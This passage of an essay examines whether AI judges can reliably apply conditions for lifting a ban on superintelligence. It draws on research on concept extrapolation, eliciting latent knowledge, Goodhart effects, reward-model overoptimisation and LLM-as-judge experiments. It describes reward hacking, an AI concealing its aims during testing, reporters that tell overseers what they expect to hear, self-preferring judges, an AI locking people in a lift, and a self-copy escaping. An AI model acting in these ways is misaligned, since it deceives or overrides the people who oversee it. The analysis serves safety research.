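Whoever writes the condition could also attach examples, such as 100 past events labelled "serious" or "not serious", and have the judge extend the pattern. Armstrong calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" when the goal is carried across the break. His sequence of posts *Concept Extrapolation* mentions the extreme case of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

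He and his colleagues made a benchmark from pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad", so an AI can't determine from them whether its goal concerns the expression or the text. Later pictures show smiling faces labelled "sad". The AI should detect that the expression and the text no longer match, and produce a candidate goal for each.

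The AI could have found many more candidates. In a similar task with pairs of handwritten digits, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that would sort the training pictures correctly. The new data the AI sees determines which features are worth separating.

Filan illustrates this difficulty in the interview with the Bitcoin blockchain, which grows longer almost every day, so every day is in some respect unprecedented. Past examples fit both a rule that continues as before and one that reverses at the next block. Armstrong agrees that the number of possible extrapolations is always growing, but says that the number of useful ones is not. He would ignore any extrapolation that reverses for no reason, as scientists do with similar puzzles about ordinary predictions.

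That answer works well for the blockchain but, as Armstrong acknowledges, it relies on human judgement about which novelties matter. That judgement is clearest where people already understand the domain. With a new kind of AI, they may not know whether a novelty is as trivial as one more block or fundamental.

Armstrong also suggests combining the candidate readings conservatively, so that no plausible reading does very badly. He calls this a placeholder for a full method. It works for goals that can be traded off, such as liberty and freedom from pain, but fails when one reading requires lifting the ban and another requires keeping it. The cautious choice would be to lift the ban only when every candidate reading is satisfied. If there were five readings and a safe system had an independent 90% chance of satisfying each, it would satisfy all five only 59% of the time. A single absurd reading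 could keep the ban in place forever, so someone would still have to exclude the absurd ones.

Armstrong's favourite example of successful concept extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He sees a fairly straight line between them, even though the result contradicts what the original authors meant. Most people today would be glad of that outcome, but it also means that the original authors might have refused an extrapolation that later generations judge faithful. Armstrong thinks no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, so people will have to find out by experiment.

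### Relying on concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that some concepts are so useful that any intelligent judge would have them. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, summarises it as the claim that some low-dimensional summaries of the world are natural, in the sense that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind can be certain that another has its concept in some form. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

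- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable on its own is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is the standard example. Anyone can measure the temperature of a gas from either of two small regions, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the second region from the detailed state of the first.

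The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers if, and only if, hers is a natural latent. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable, so if each of them reveals Λ, Bob's variable must reveal it too. Conversely, Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so to have the guarantee, Alice needs a concept she could recover from either one.

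The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. The theorem implies that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

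This means drafters can test a clause's wording by asking whether a judge could recover the concept from each of several pieces of evidence. Training compute does fairly well, since inspectors could estimate it from a data centre's power use or from the records of its chips. A hidden aim, which is what a safety condition most needs to refer to, does badly. Suppose the evidence is an AI's behaviour during testing and its behaviour after release. If the AI conceals its aim during testing, its behaviour there doesn't reveal the aim, and redundancy fails.

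Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist, and their theorem assumes that both agents agree about the observables. So there is no general guarantee that a concept will carry over to a judge with a different theory. Some possible judge would lack the concept, but an actual AI judge might well have it.

There is evidence that minds often converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks. It is less clear whether AI models are converging on a single view of the world. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 study that revisited an influential claim by MIT researchers that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable. The EPFL team examined what the similarity scores meant and found a more complex picture.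 *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also from 2026, examines the further claim that a unified structure of reality drives the convergence, and argues that such claims shift from an engineering idea of representation to a more philosophical one.

The reason models agree matters for a ban. A very different future judge should agree with them if they agree because of how the world is structured, but it might not if they agree because companies train them on similar human text and photographs. Agreement on ordinary cases can also fail when someone deliberately looks for exceptions. Image classifiers and people usually give the same answer about a photograph of an apple, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier call it a toaster.

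### Asking the judge what it knows

Perhaps the judge already has the information needed to determine whether the condition holds as its writers meant it, and people only need to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studies this problem. Its example is a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. The AI may have worked out what the thief did in order to predict that picture.

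So its makers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where humans are sure of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. One, the direct translator, converts the AI's own understanding into human concepts. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and then the human simulator is wrong. An AI judge trained this way could report that no serious incident had occurred just because human inspectors would have believed that.

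Christiano and colleagues test several ways of favouring the translator. Simpler reporters might be more honest, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as the AI's own model becomes larger and stranger, the translator gets more complicated and eventually loses this advantage. They find limiting the reporter's computing time somewhat more promising, since a translator can reuse work the AI has already done, but they can't show that this would always be enough. In their worst case, the best model of the world doesn't contain concepts such as "diamond", so the human's question has no obvious counterpart in it.

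Christiano and colleagues look for any possible case in which a method could fail, so their counterexamples don't show that failure is likely. They also have some hope for the worst case, because people who could examine the AI's model might recognise the right correspondence in far less time than they would have needed to discover the model themselves. A 2026 paper, *Constituting What Counts*, would shift the effort from asking whether an AI can learn the right ontology to building a meeting point between the human's picture of the world and the AI's, so that the AI's reasoning remains answerable to what people care about.

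### Returning the question to people

The last remedy is a clause that suspends automatic lifting if its terms stop fitting and has a human panel decide what they should mean. Communities often make such decisions. Shapiro and Roberts list three ways to handle an unforeseen case: decide it one way or the other, let the word take on more than one meaning, or coin new words such as "gestational mother". Reviewers could do the same with "training run".

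They would first have to learn that a term no longer fits. The AI judge may be the only one in a position to notice, and it might apply the old term to the new case without flagging the problem. Armstrong's approach suggests having the judge keep several readings of each term and refer the matter to people as soon as those readings give different results. In the earlier example, the three ways of counting compute would do so on the first day. This check will miss a problem if all the readings contain the same mistake.

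The reviewers might also fail to understand the new concepts. If the judge's model of the world has no concept like "defect", its explanation may mean little to the reviewers, and they would have to rely on the judge to interpret itself. This seems the most serious weakness of human review, and it is worst for the most advanced judges. It matters less if the concepts change in steps that people can follow.

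The rules also need to cover the period while a term is under review. If the ban stays in force, officials who dislike the technology can prolong the review, but if it lapses, developers gain by building systems that the old terms don't fit. A reasonable compromise would keep the ban in force under its broadest reading and require the reviewers to publish a decision by a deadline. An AI enforcer would have to recognise the reviewers and accept their new wording. The term "human body", as a description of the reviewers, could also become unclear if its members came to rely on AI advisers for most of their decisions.

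## Theory and simulation of what happens when developers optimise for the condition

A condition can stop working even if its meaning stays the same, because people who want the ban lifted will concentrate on whatever the judge measures. Permission to train above the limit in the sample clause could be worth billions of dollars. A company can get it by making AI safer, or it can look for an easier way to find 95 of 100 planted defects. Even a company that never cheats will tend to fund the research that raises its score fastest, and after several years its methods will suit the audit better than the underlying problem.

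This is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. An unlock condition has the same form as the model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), in which a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and permits any state of the world in which M reaches a threshold c.

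### Four ways for the measure to fail

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose audited systems score 80 on average, and a fifth of the variance in scores is luck. If the luck and the real differences both follow a normal distribution, a system that scores 95 would average about 92 if auditors tested it many times. Every inexact measure has this problem, but regulators can estimate the shortfall and ask for a higher score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique, favours reserving Goodhart's name for things that go wrong unexpectedly, which would exclude the regressional effect.

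The extremal effect occurs when selection pushes the measure beyond the range in which people learned to trust it. In ordinary models, if planted defects are easy to find, real ones probably are too. A developer who tries thousands of designs and keeps the highest scorer may end up with one in which the planted defects are easy to find but the real ones are in places the audit tools can't read. Raising the threshold could make this worse, because developers would have to search further from familiar designs.

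In the causal effect, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the incident record and safety. Officials eager to complete five years without a serious incident could confine all AI systems to sealed test sites. Incidents would become rare because the systems had little contact with the public, so the clean record would be weak evidence that wider use is safe.

The adversarial effect involves other people with their own goals. A developer who must prove that a system meets "a stated safety specification" has a reason to lobby for a weak specification. An auditor whose pay depends on the score could plant obvious defects. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

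### Measuring the damage in a simulation

To measure a Goodhart effect, researchers need to know the true value that the proxy is supposed to track. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built an artificial setting where they knew this value. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, which are now many generations old.

Companies often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the large model.

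The simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the system from its starting policy (its original way of answering) by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the results fit this formula:

True score = d(a − b × d)

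The constant a describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b how quickly it begins to do harm. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to 0 at d = 10, while the measured score keeps rising. For illustration, suppose the measured score equals d. A regulator who demands a measured score of 2 then gets a true score of 1.6. Demanding 5 raises the true score to 2.5, but demanding 8 lowers it to 1.6 again. Past the peak, a stricter condition admits worse systems, which doesn't happen when the only problem is luck in the audit.

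Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so the numbers above illustrate the shape of the curve and don't come from an experiment. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself step by step, can reach much larger values of d. Its results followed a slightly different formula, d(a − b × log d).

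Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attributed b mostly to the extremal effect, and linked the regressional effect to the gap between a and the slope of the measured score. They did not expect the adversarial effect, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the formulas might break down for models that could, and an unlock condition for superintelligence would have to cope with such models.

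### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for ground truth.

It is less clear that a decline must always come. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods similar to best-of-n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when extra samples keep helping and when they lead to reward hacking (high scores earned in ways the designers didn't intend). On datasets where hacking occurred, stopping early gave better results than ordinary best-of-n and used less computation.

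The most important revision concerns the amount of evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model where answers' true scores are independent and normally distributed:

True gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed divergence (d² in the earlier notation), M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimising. In experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the truth and used up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak score. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%,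 while a straight line in M accounted for 57.1%.

The ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. If judgements of safety behave similarly, regulators can't make a condition much more robust just by collecting more labelled examples. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

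Larger models don't remove the problem either. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best combination of a 32-billion-parameter model and an improved reward still left hacking at 11.9%.

### When rare errors dominate

The harm also depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask what the average V is when U exceeds a threshold t. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

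- If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V of whatever passes falls back to the ordinary average as t rises. Passing an extremely strict test then reveals nothing.
- If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V of whatever passes grows without limit as t rises.

Both results assume the error is independent of the true value, and the first also requires a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail.

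Suppose one system in a million is good enough to earn a perfect audit score, and one in a thousand gets a perfect score through a bug in the scoring software. About 999 of every 1,000 perfect scores would then come from the bug. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a measure can even be worse than uninformative. If its error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

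Kwa and colleagues also prove that with heavy-tailed error, a policy can get an arbitrarily high measured score while hardly diverging from where it started. So a rule that new systems must stay close to an approved design might not help.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using random text, text written by a language model and a search for high-scoring inputs. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is reassuring, but light-tailed and independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, V. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution and the measure is exact, except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Although the measure is unbiased everywhere, a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to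 come from a system with V between −1 and 1 than from one with V above 6.

An audit could easily have this flaw. Its scores might be consistent for designs that auditors understand well and erratic for all others. The highest scores would then go mostly to the designs that auditors understand least.

### When more optimisation must hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline geometrically. The agent is in a world with finitely many states and actions. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between the true reward and the proxy measures how much they disagree.

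The argument can be pictured as a walk in a walled field. Someone wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. At first, this takes them north as well as east. When they reach a wall, they follow it in whichever direction is closer to north-east. If the wall runs slightly south of east, they end up moving away from their goal. Similarly, optimising a proxy does harm when it reaches a limit on what is possible and can improve the proxy further only by moving away from the true goal. This is more likely when the angle between the proxy and the true goal is large, and it becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

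They found a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. That percentage doesn't measure how often the same would happen to an audit. They also cite an earlier proof that only trivial proxies are guaranteed to be unhackable.

If designers know an upper limit θ on the angle, they can stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. This rule prevented every drop in the experiments. But because it guards against all the true rewards that fit within the angle, it usually stops too soon. On average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the world. In a ban, that loss would mean needless delay. If designers underestimate the angle, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all. Regulators would therefore need a good estimate of how wrong their own measure might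 be, which may be the hardest number to obtain.

### Fifty attempts at a two per cent chance

Developers can also pass by trying many times. Suppose an unsafe system passes the audit with probability 2%. If developers make 50 independent attempts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The next table shows results when any system that passes must also pass a second, independent audit, which an unsafe system also passes 2% of the time.

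| Attempts | One audit | Two independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 8% |

The second audit guards against lucky passes with only a small increase in needless delays. If a safe system passes each audit 92% of the time, requiring it to pass both raises the chance of a needless delay from 8% to about 15%, while the chance that the ban is wrongly lifted after 50 attempts falls by a factor of about 30.

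Limiting attempts also works, but only if all developers share one limit. To keep the total risk from a single audit below 5%, regulators could allow at most two attempts. If 25 companies had two attempts each, the risk would be back at 64%. The limit also fails if developers can rehearse. A company with a copy of the audit could run it privately on 50 systems and submit only one that passed, and regulators would record a single attempt.

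The 64% figure assumes that audit results are independent, which is a strong assumption. It fits 50 different systems, or one system whose result depends on chance each time. But an unsafe system with a lasting feature that fools this kind of audit will pass every time, so a second audit of the same kind adds nothing. A system without that feature may fail all 50 attempts.

Reusing a test breaks independence in another way, because developers learn from their failures. If each failure raised the chance of passing the same test by one percentage point, a developer would have a 49% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Using a new test each time would keep that chance at 18%, provided developers learnt nothing general about how the auditors write tests.

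Fresh tests have diminishing returns against over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate that replacing the reward model over k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final true score, assuming a and b stay constant across rounds. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from ten to twenty. Their calculation also implies that fresh rounds do not reduce the regressional effect.

### Defences and what they cost

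Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that the nature of metrics makes some distortion unavoidable, so a regulator can at best reduce it.

Hidden tests mainly address the adversarial effect. They stop developers from tuning a system to the test questions, a familiar problem with public AI benchmarks. Secrecy helps less if the system can recognise that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, and every published result reveals something about the test. Secrecy can also harm honest developers, because a company that fails without learning why may spend years fixing the wrong thing.

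Several independent measures reduce the regressional effect, since luck on one is unlikely to recur on another. They help against gaming only if no single trick beats them all. If an unsafe system has a 2% chance of passing each of two independent audits, it passes both about once in 2,500 attempts. But if one attempt in a hundred uses a trick that fools both, at least 1% of attempts succeed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that legal-reasoning models trained against a reward that relied on surface features became wordier, cited more sources and refused to commit themselves. They gamed the diagnostic score meant to detect this as well. Extra measures also delay safe systems, since each one is another chance to fail.

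Random inspection is a good way to check the five-year record. If inspectors visit a random tenth of sites and a company hides incidents at 20 of them, they will visit at least one of those 20 about 88% of the time, but they will miss a single hidden incident nine times out of ten. Inspectors can also detect the causal problem by finding that a clean record comes from systems hardly anyone uses. Inspections add almost no delay, but they can't correct a measure that is wrong even when everyone reports honestly.

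Penalties for failed applications discourage developers from submitting unsafe systems in the hope that they pass by chance. Suppose a permit is worth $10 billion and an unsafe system has a 2% chance of getting it. A penalty of about $204 million makes applying unprofitable, while a developer with a 92% chance would pay only about $16 million in penalties on average. This works if developers know whether their systems are safe. Overconfident companies will still apply, and cautious ones may wait years to become more certain. If the permit is worth $1 trillion, the penalty has to be about $20 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. A large penalty reduces repeated attempts, but it also gives anyone who does apply a stronger reason to cheat, which could worsen the adversarial effect.

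Separating the people who build the system from those who design the test also addresses the adversarial effect. It removes the easiest form of manipulation, in which a company writes a test it already knows it can pass. But outsiders understand the system less well, so they need time to learn, which delays the decision, and they may rely on measures that stop working for unfamiliar designs.

The extremal effect is the hardest to defend against, because the relationship is most likely to break down in systems more powerful than the ban allows, and auditors have no such systems to examine. Raising the limit in small steps would give them a few to examine. Regulators could also treat an unusually high score as a reason for closer examination. If the best-understood systems find 96 or 97 of 100 defects and a new design finds all of them, auditors could check the new design by other methods before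 accepting the result. That would delay some excellent systems, but it would remove much of the reward for pushing the score as high as possible.

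## Experiments on AI systems as judges of stated conditions

An unlock condition is only useful if the judge can tell whether it holds. Nobody has asked an AI system to rule on the end of a technology ban, but researchers have tested language models on the related tasks of interpreting contracts, settling forecasting questions, marking work against a list of criteria and reviewing safety cases. The models do well when the wording is clear and the facts are easy to look up. They can go wrong when the condition is ambiguous, the evidence is missing or false, or the model itself is biased, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

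### Ambiguous conditions

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 invented insurance claims and compared the answers with those of more than 1,300 people. In one claim, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people thought the policy covered her.

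The researchers phrased each question in nine ways, such as by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or asking whether the policy did not cover the loss. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, at least one rewording changed the answer. Some of the wordings were double negatives that would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome ones, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time. GPT-4 did best, matching the majority of people on 83% of the claims when given its best wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched on 61%.

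*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes gave a different answer about which party should win, even though the researchers had set them to be as predictable as possible.

Companies have since replaced all these models. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the best commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, but still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. If any of this sensitivity remains, a developer applying to have a ban lifted could try different phrasings until one got a favorable answer. Regulators could prevent that by fixing the question in advance, asking it in several ways, and treating the case as undecided if the answers differ.

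Yes-or-no grading also helps. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders of AI-written research reports, using a benchmark with 2,593 criteria. When the models graded each criterion only as met or not met, their agreement with humans was 0.72 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they could also give partial credit, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. The best agreement between humans was still at least 12 percentage points higher than the best model's agreement with humans.

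Another approach is to tell the judge how to interpret the rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, applied rules to 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. A panel of models became more consistent when the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, and also when they prescribed a method of interpretation. In an informal trial without a prescribed method, they had GPT-4 play a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 decided to lock two passengers in the lift for their own safety.

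A consistent judge may still be too literal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. This suits a judge who must apply a condition as written, but less so if following the wording would defeat the condition's purpose. A disputed term may also have no single correct meaning in the penumbra that Hart described, yet people who ask a model what such a term means usually assume it has one (*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026).

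### Missing or false evidence

Resolving forecasting questions tests whether a judge can establish facts. In Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later searched the web for the outcomes. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro answered each question, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in if they disagreed.

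An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. In two, the agents gave the wrong answer to a question that could be answered. In the other two, they answered yes or no when they should have cancelled the question because the data it depended on were unavailable. The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed cancelling, and the agents had cancelled one of them. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have cancelled any of the 1,499. They tended to trust the snippets in search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

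If nobody has published the incident records, an AI judge should report that it can't tell whether there was an incident, and the ban should stay. Treating missing records as evidence that there was no incident could be a serious mistake, because the ban might be relaxed while it is still needed. The judge could be required to identify the admissible evidence before giving any verdict, but that won't help if the sources are wrong or conflict. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports over 95% accuracy for an earlier system that looked up answers on the web, and attributes half of the discrepancies to contradictory information online.

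### Favouring its own kind

Researchers can tell when an AI judge wrongly passes a computer program by running the program. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs would pass 5,685 tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own programs as in those written by unrelated models. The other judges had much lower ratios, and two or three showed no bias of this kind on code.

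One possible explanation is that the judge recognises its own work and favours it, in which case regulators could hide who made what. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this remedy. In a task that removed differences in writing style, self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to work labelled "self" and lower scores to work labelled "other", even if the label was false.

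Alternatively, the judge might have misunderstood the problem both when it wrote the program and when it marked it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that errors on hard problems can look like favouritism, and proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats those of an equally capable model. Hiding the author's name would not correct a misunderstanding shared by the author and the judge. An AI judge could therefore be least able to find faults in systems built like itself.

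The problem extends beyond a model's own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured models that function similarly to them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, tested statistically whether a model could replace a human marker. When compared with an expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by AI. Developers would probably use AI to help prepare much of the evidence for lifting a ban, so a judge's good record on human work may not carry over to that evidence.

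### Safety cases

There is little research on whether AI can review a safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 and 2025 score four engineering safety and security cases on criteria such as clarity and strength of argument. The models' average scores were similar, but their individual scores agreed about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa is a strict measure here because it counts scores of 2 and 3 as complete disagreement. The study also had no agreed correct reviews for comparison, and a single researcher rated the quality of all the models' reviews.

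The models found real faults. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the danger of overdoses had been dealt with. Human experts don't provide a firm standard either. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts who rated AI-written objections to a safety case.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a thorough human review, in which six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The published case did not specify whether "the model" included added tools and memory, or which teams at Google would use it. An AI judge reading the same document would lack the same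 information, and the forecasting results suggest that it might give a verdict anyway.

The reviewers also challenged the claim that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do severe harm. They cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. This objection relies on evidence from outside the document, so a judge that only checks a case for internal consistency would miss it.

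### Why a high average can mislead

Suppose 950 of 1,000 decisions are easy and 50 are contested. A judge that gets 99% of the easy ones right and guesses at random between two options on the contested ones will be right about 97% of the time. A decision to lift a ban on superintelligence would almost certainly be contested, so the judge's overall accuracy would be no guide to whether it would get that decision right.

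Test sets often exclude hard cases. Bosse and colleagues kept about one in nine of their initial 14,073 questions, discarding those that seemed ambiguous, hard to settle automatically or otherwise unsuitable. This filtering is sensible for a forecasting benchmark, but regulators can't discard an unlock condition because it turns out to be hard to judge.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The official marking rules settled the score on ten answers, and all 29 markers gave those similar scores. On the contested answers, one examiner disagreed with the other two. Most models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the dissenting examiner's marks.

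Across all 15 answers, three leading models agreed with each other much more than the human examiners did. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is also chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. Someone who saw only the models' scores might conclude that the marking rules were clear. The majority reading may well be correct, but the examiners' disagreement is a sign that the rules allow another, and people would want to know that before lifting a ban.

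### Rewriting "no serious incident"

The sample clause requires five years without a "serious incident" but does not define the term. DeepMind's safety case similarly did not define "severe harm", so the external reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

Those numbers are much easier to apply. But the reviewers' examples of severe harm include the faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, a loss well below their own financial threshold.

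The same thing would happen to the clause. As an invented example, suppose its drafters replace "no serious incident" with "no single event in which an AI system causes at least 100 deaths or losses of $1 billion", and ten judges classify five events under each wording.

| Event | Judges who count it, original wording | Judges who count it, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-run chemical plant explodes and kills 120 people | 10 | 10 |
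| A trading AI loses $460 million in 45 minutes | 6 | 0 |
| An AI copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy before it does any harm | 7 | 0 |
| Small errors in AI medical advice cause 200 extra deaths over three years | 6 | 0 |
| A chatbot goes offline for a day | 0 | 0 |

With the original wording, two random judges agree 69% of the time on average. With the new wording, they always agree, but it excludes three events that most judges considered serious and the drafters wanted to include. One is the escaped copy, which people worried about superintelligence would probably care about most. The drafters could add a criterion about escaped copies, but they can only list dangers they have thought of, and an ontological shift could make parts of the list obsolete.

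Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that AI judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. They used five AI judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and a small GPT-6 model, and had an AI editor clarify the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose by 0.069 from 0.577, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

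Drafters should test a new wording of a condition on cases that people have already classified, especially the awkward ones, rather than rely only on agreement among AI judges.

A clause could also use precise criteria only for restarting the five-year clock, which any event on the list would do automatically. If five years passed without one, a human panel would still have to ask whether anything comparably serious had happened. Judges would again disagree about unlisted events, and the ban would no longer lift automatically, but the panel would at least consider the escaped copy.

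### Who certifies the judge

An AI judge trusted to certify other AI systems as safe must itself be safe. If a second AI certifies the judge, someone has to certify the second AI, and so on. The judge's own assurances don't help, because a dishonest judge would give the same ones. Developers may also be able to mislead an honest judge.

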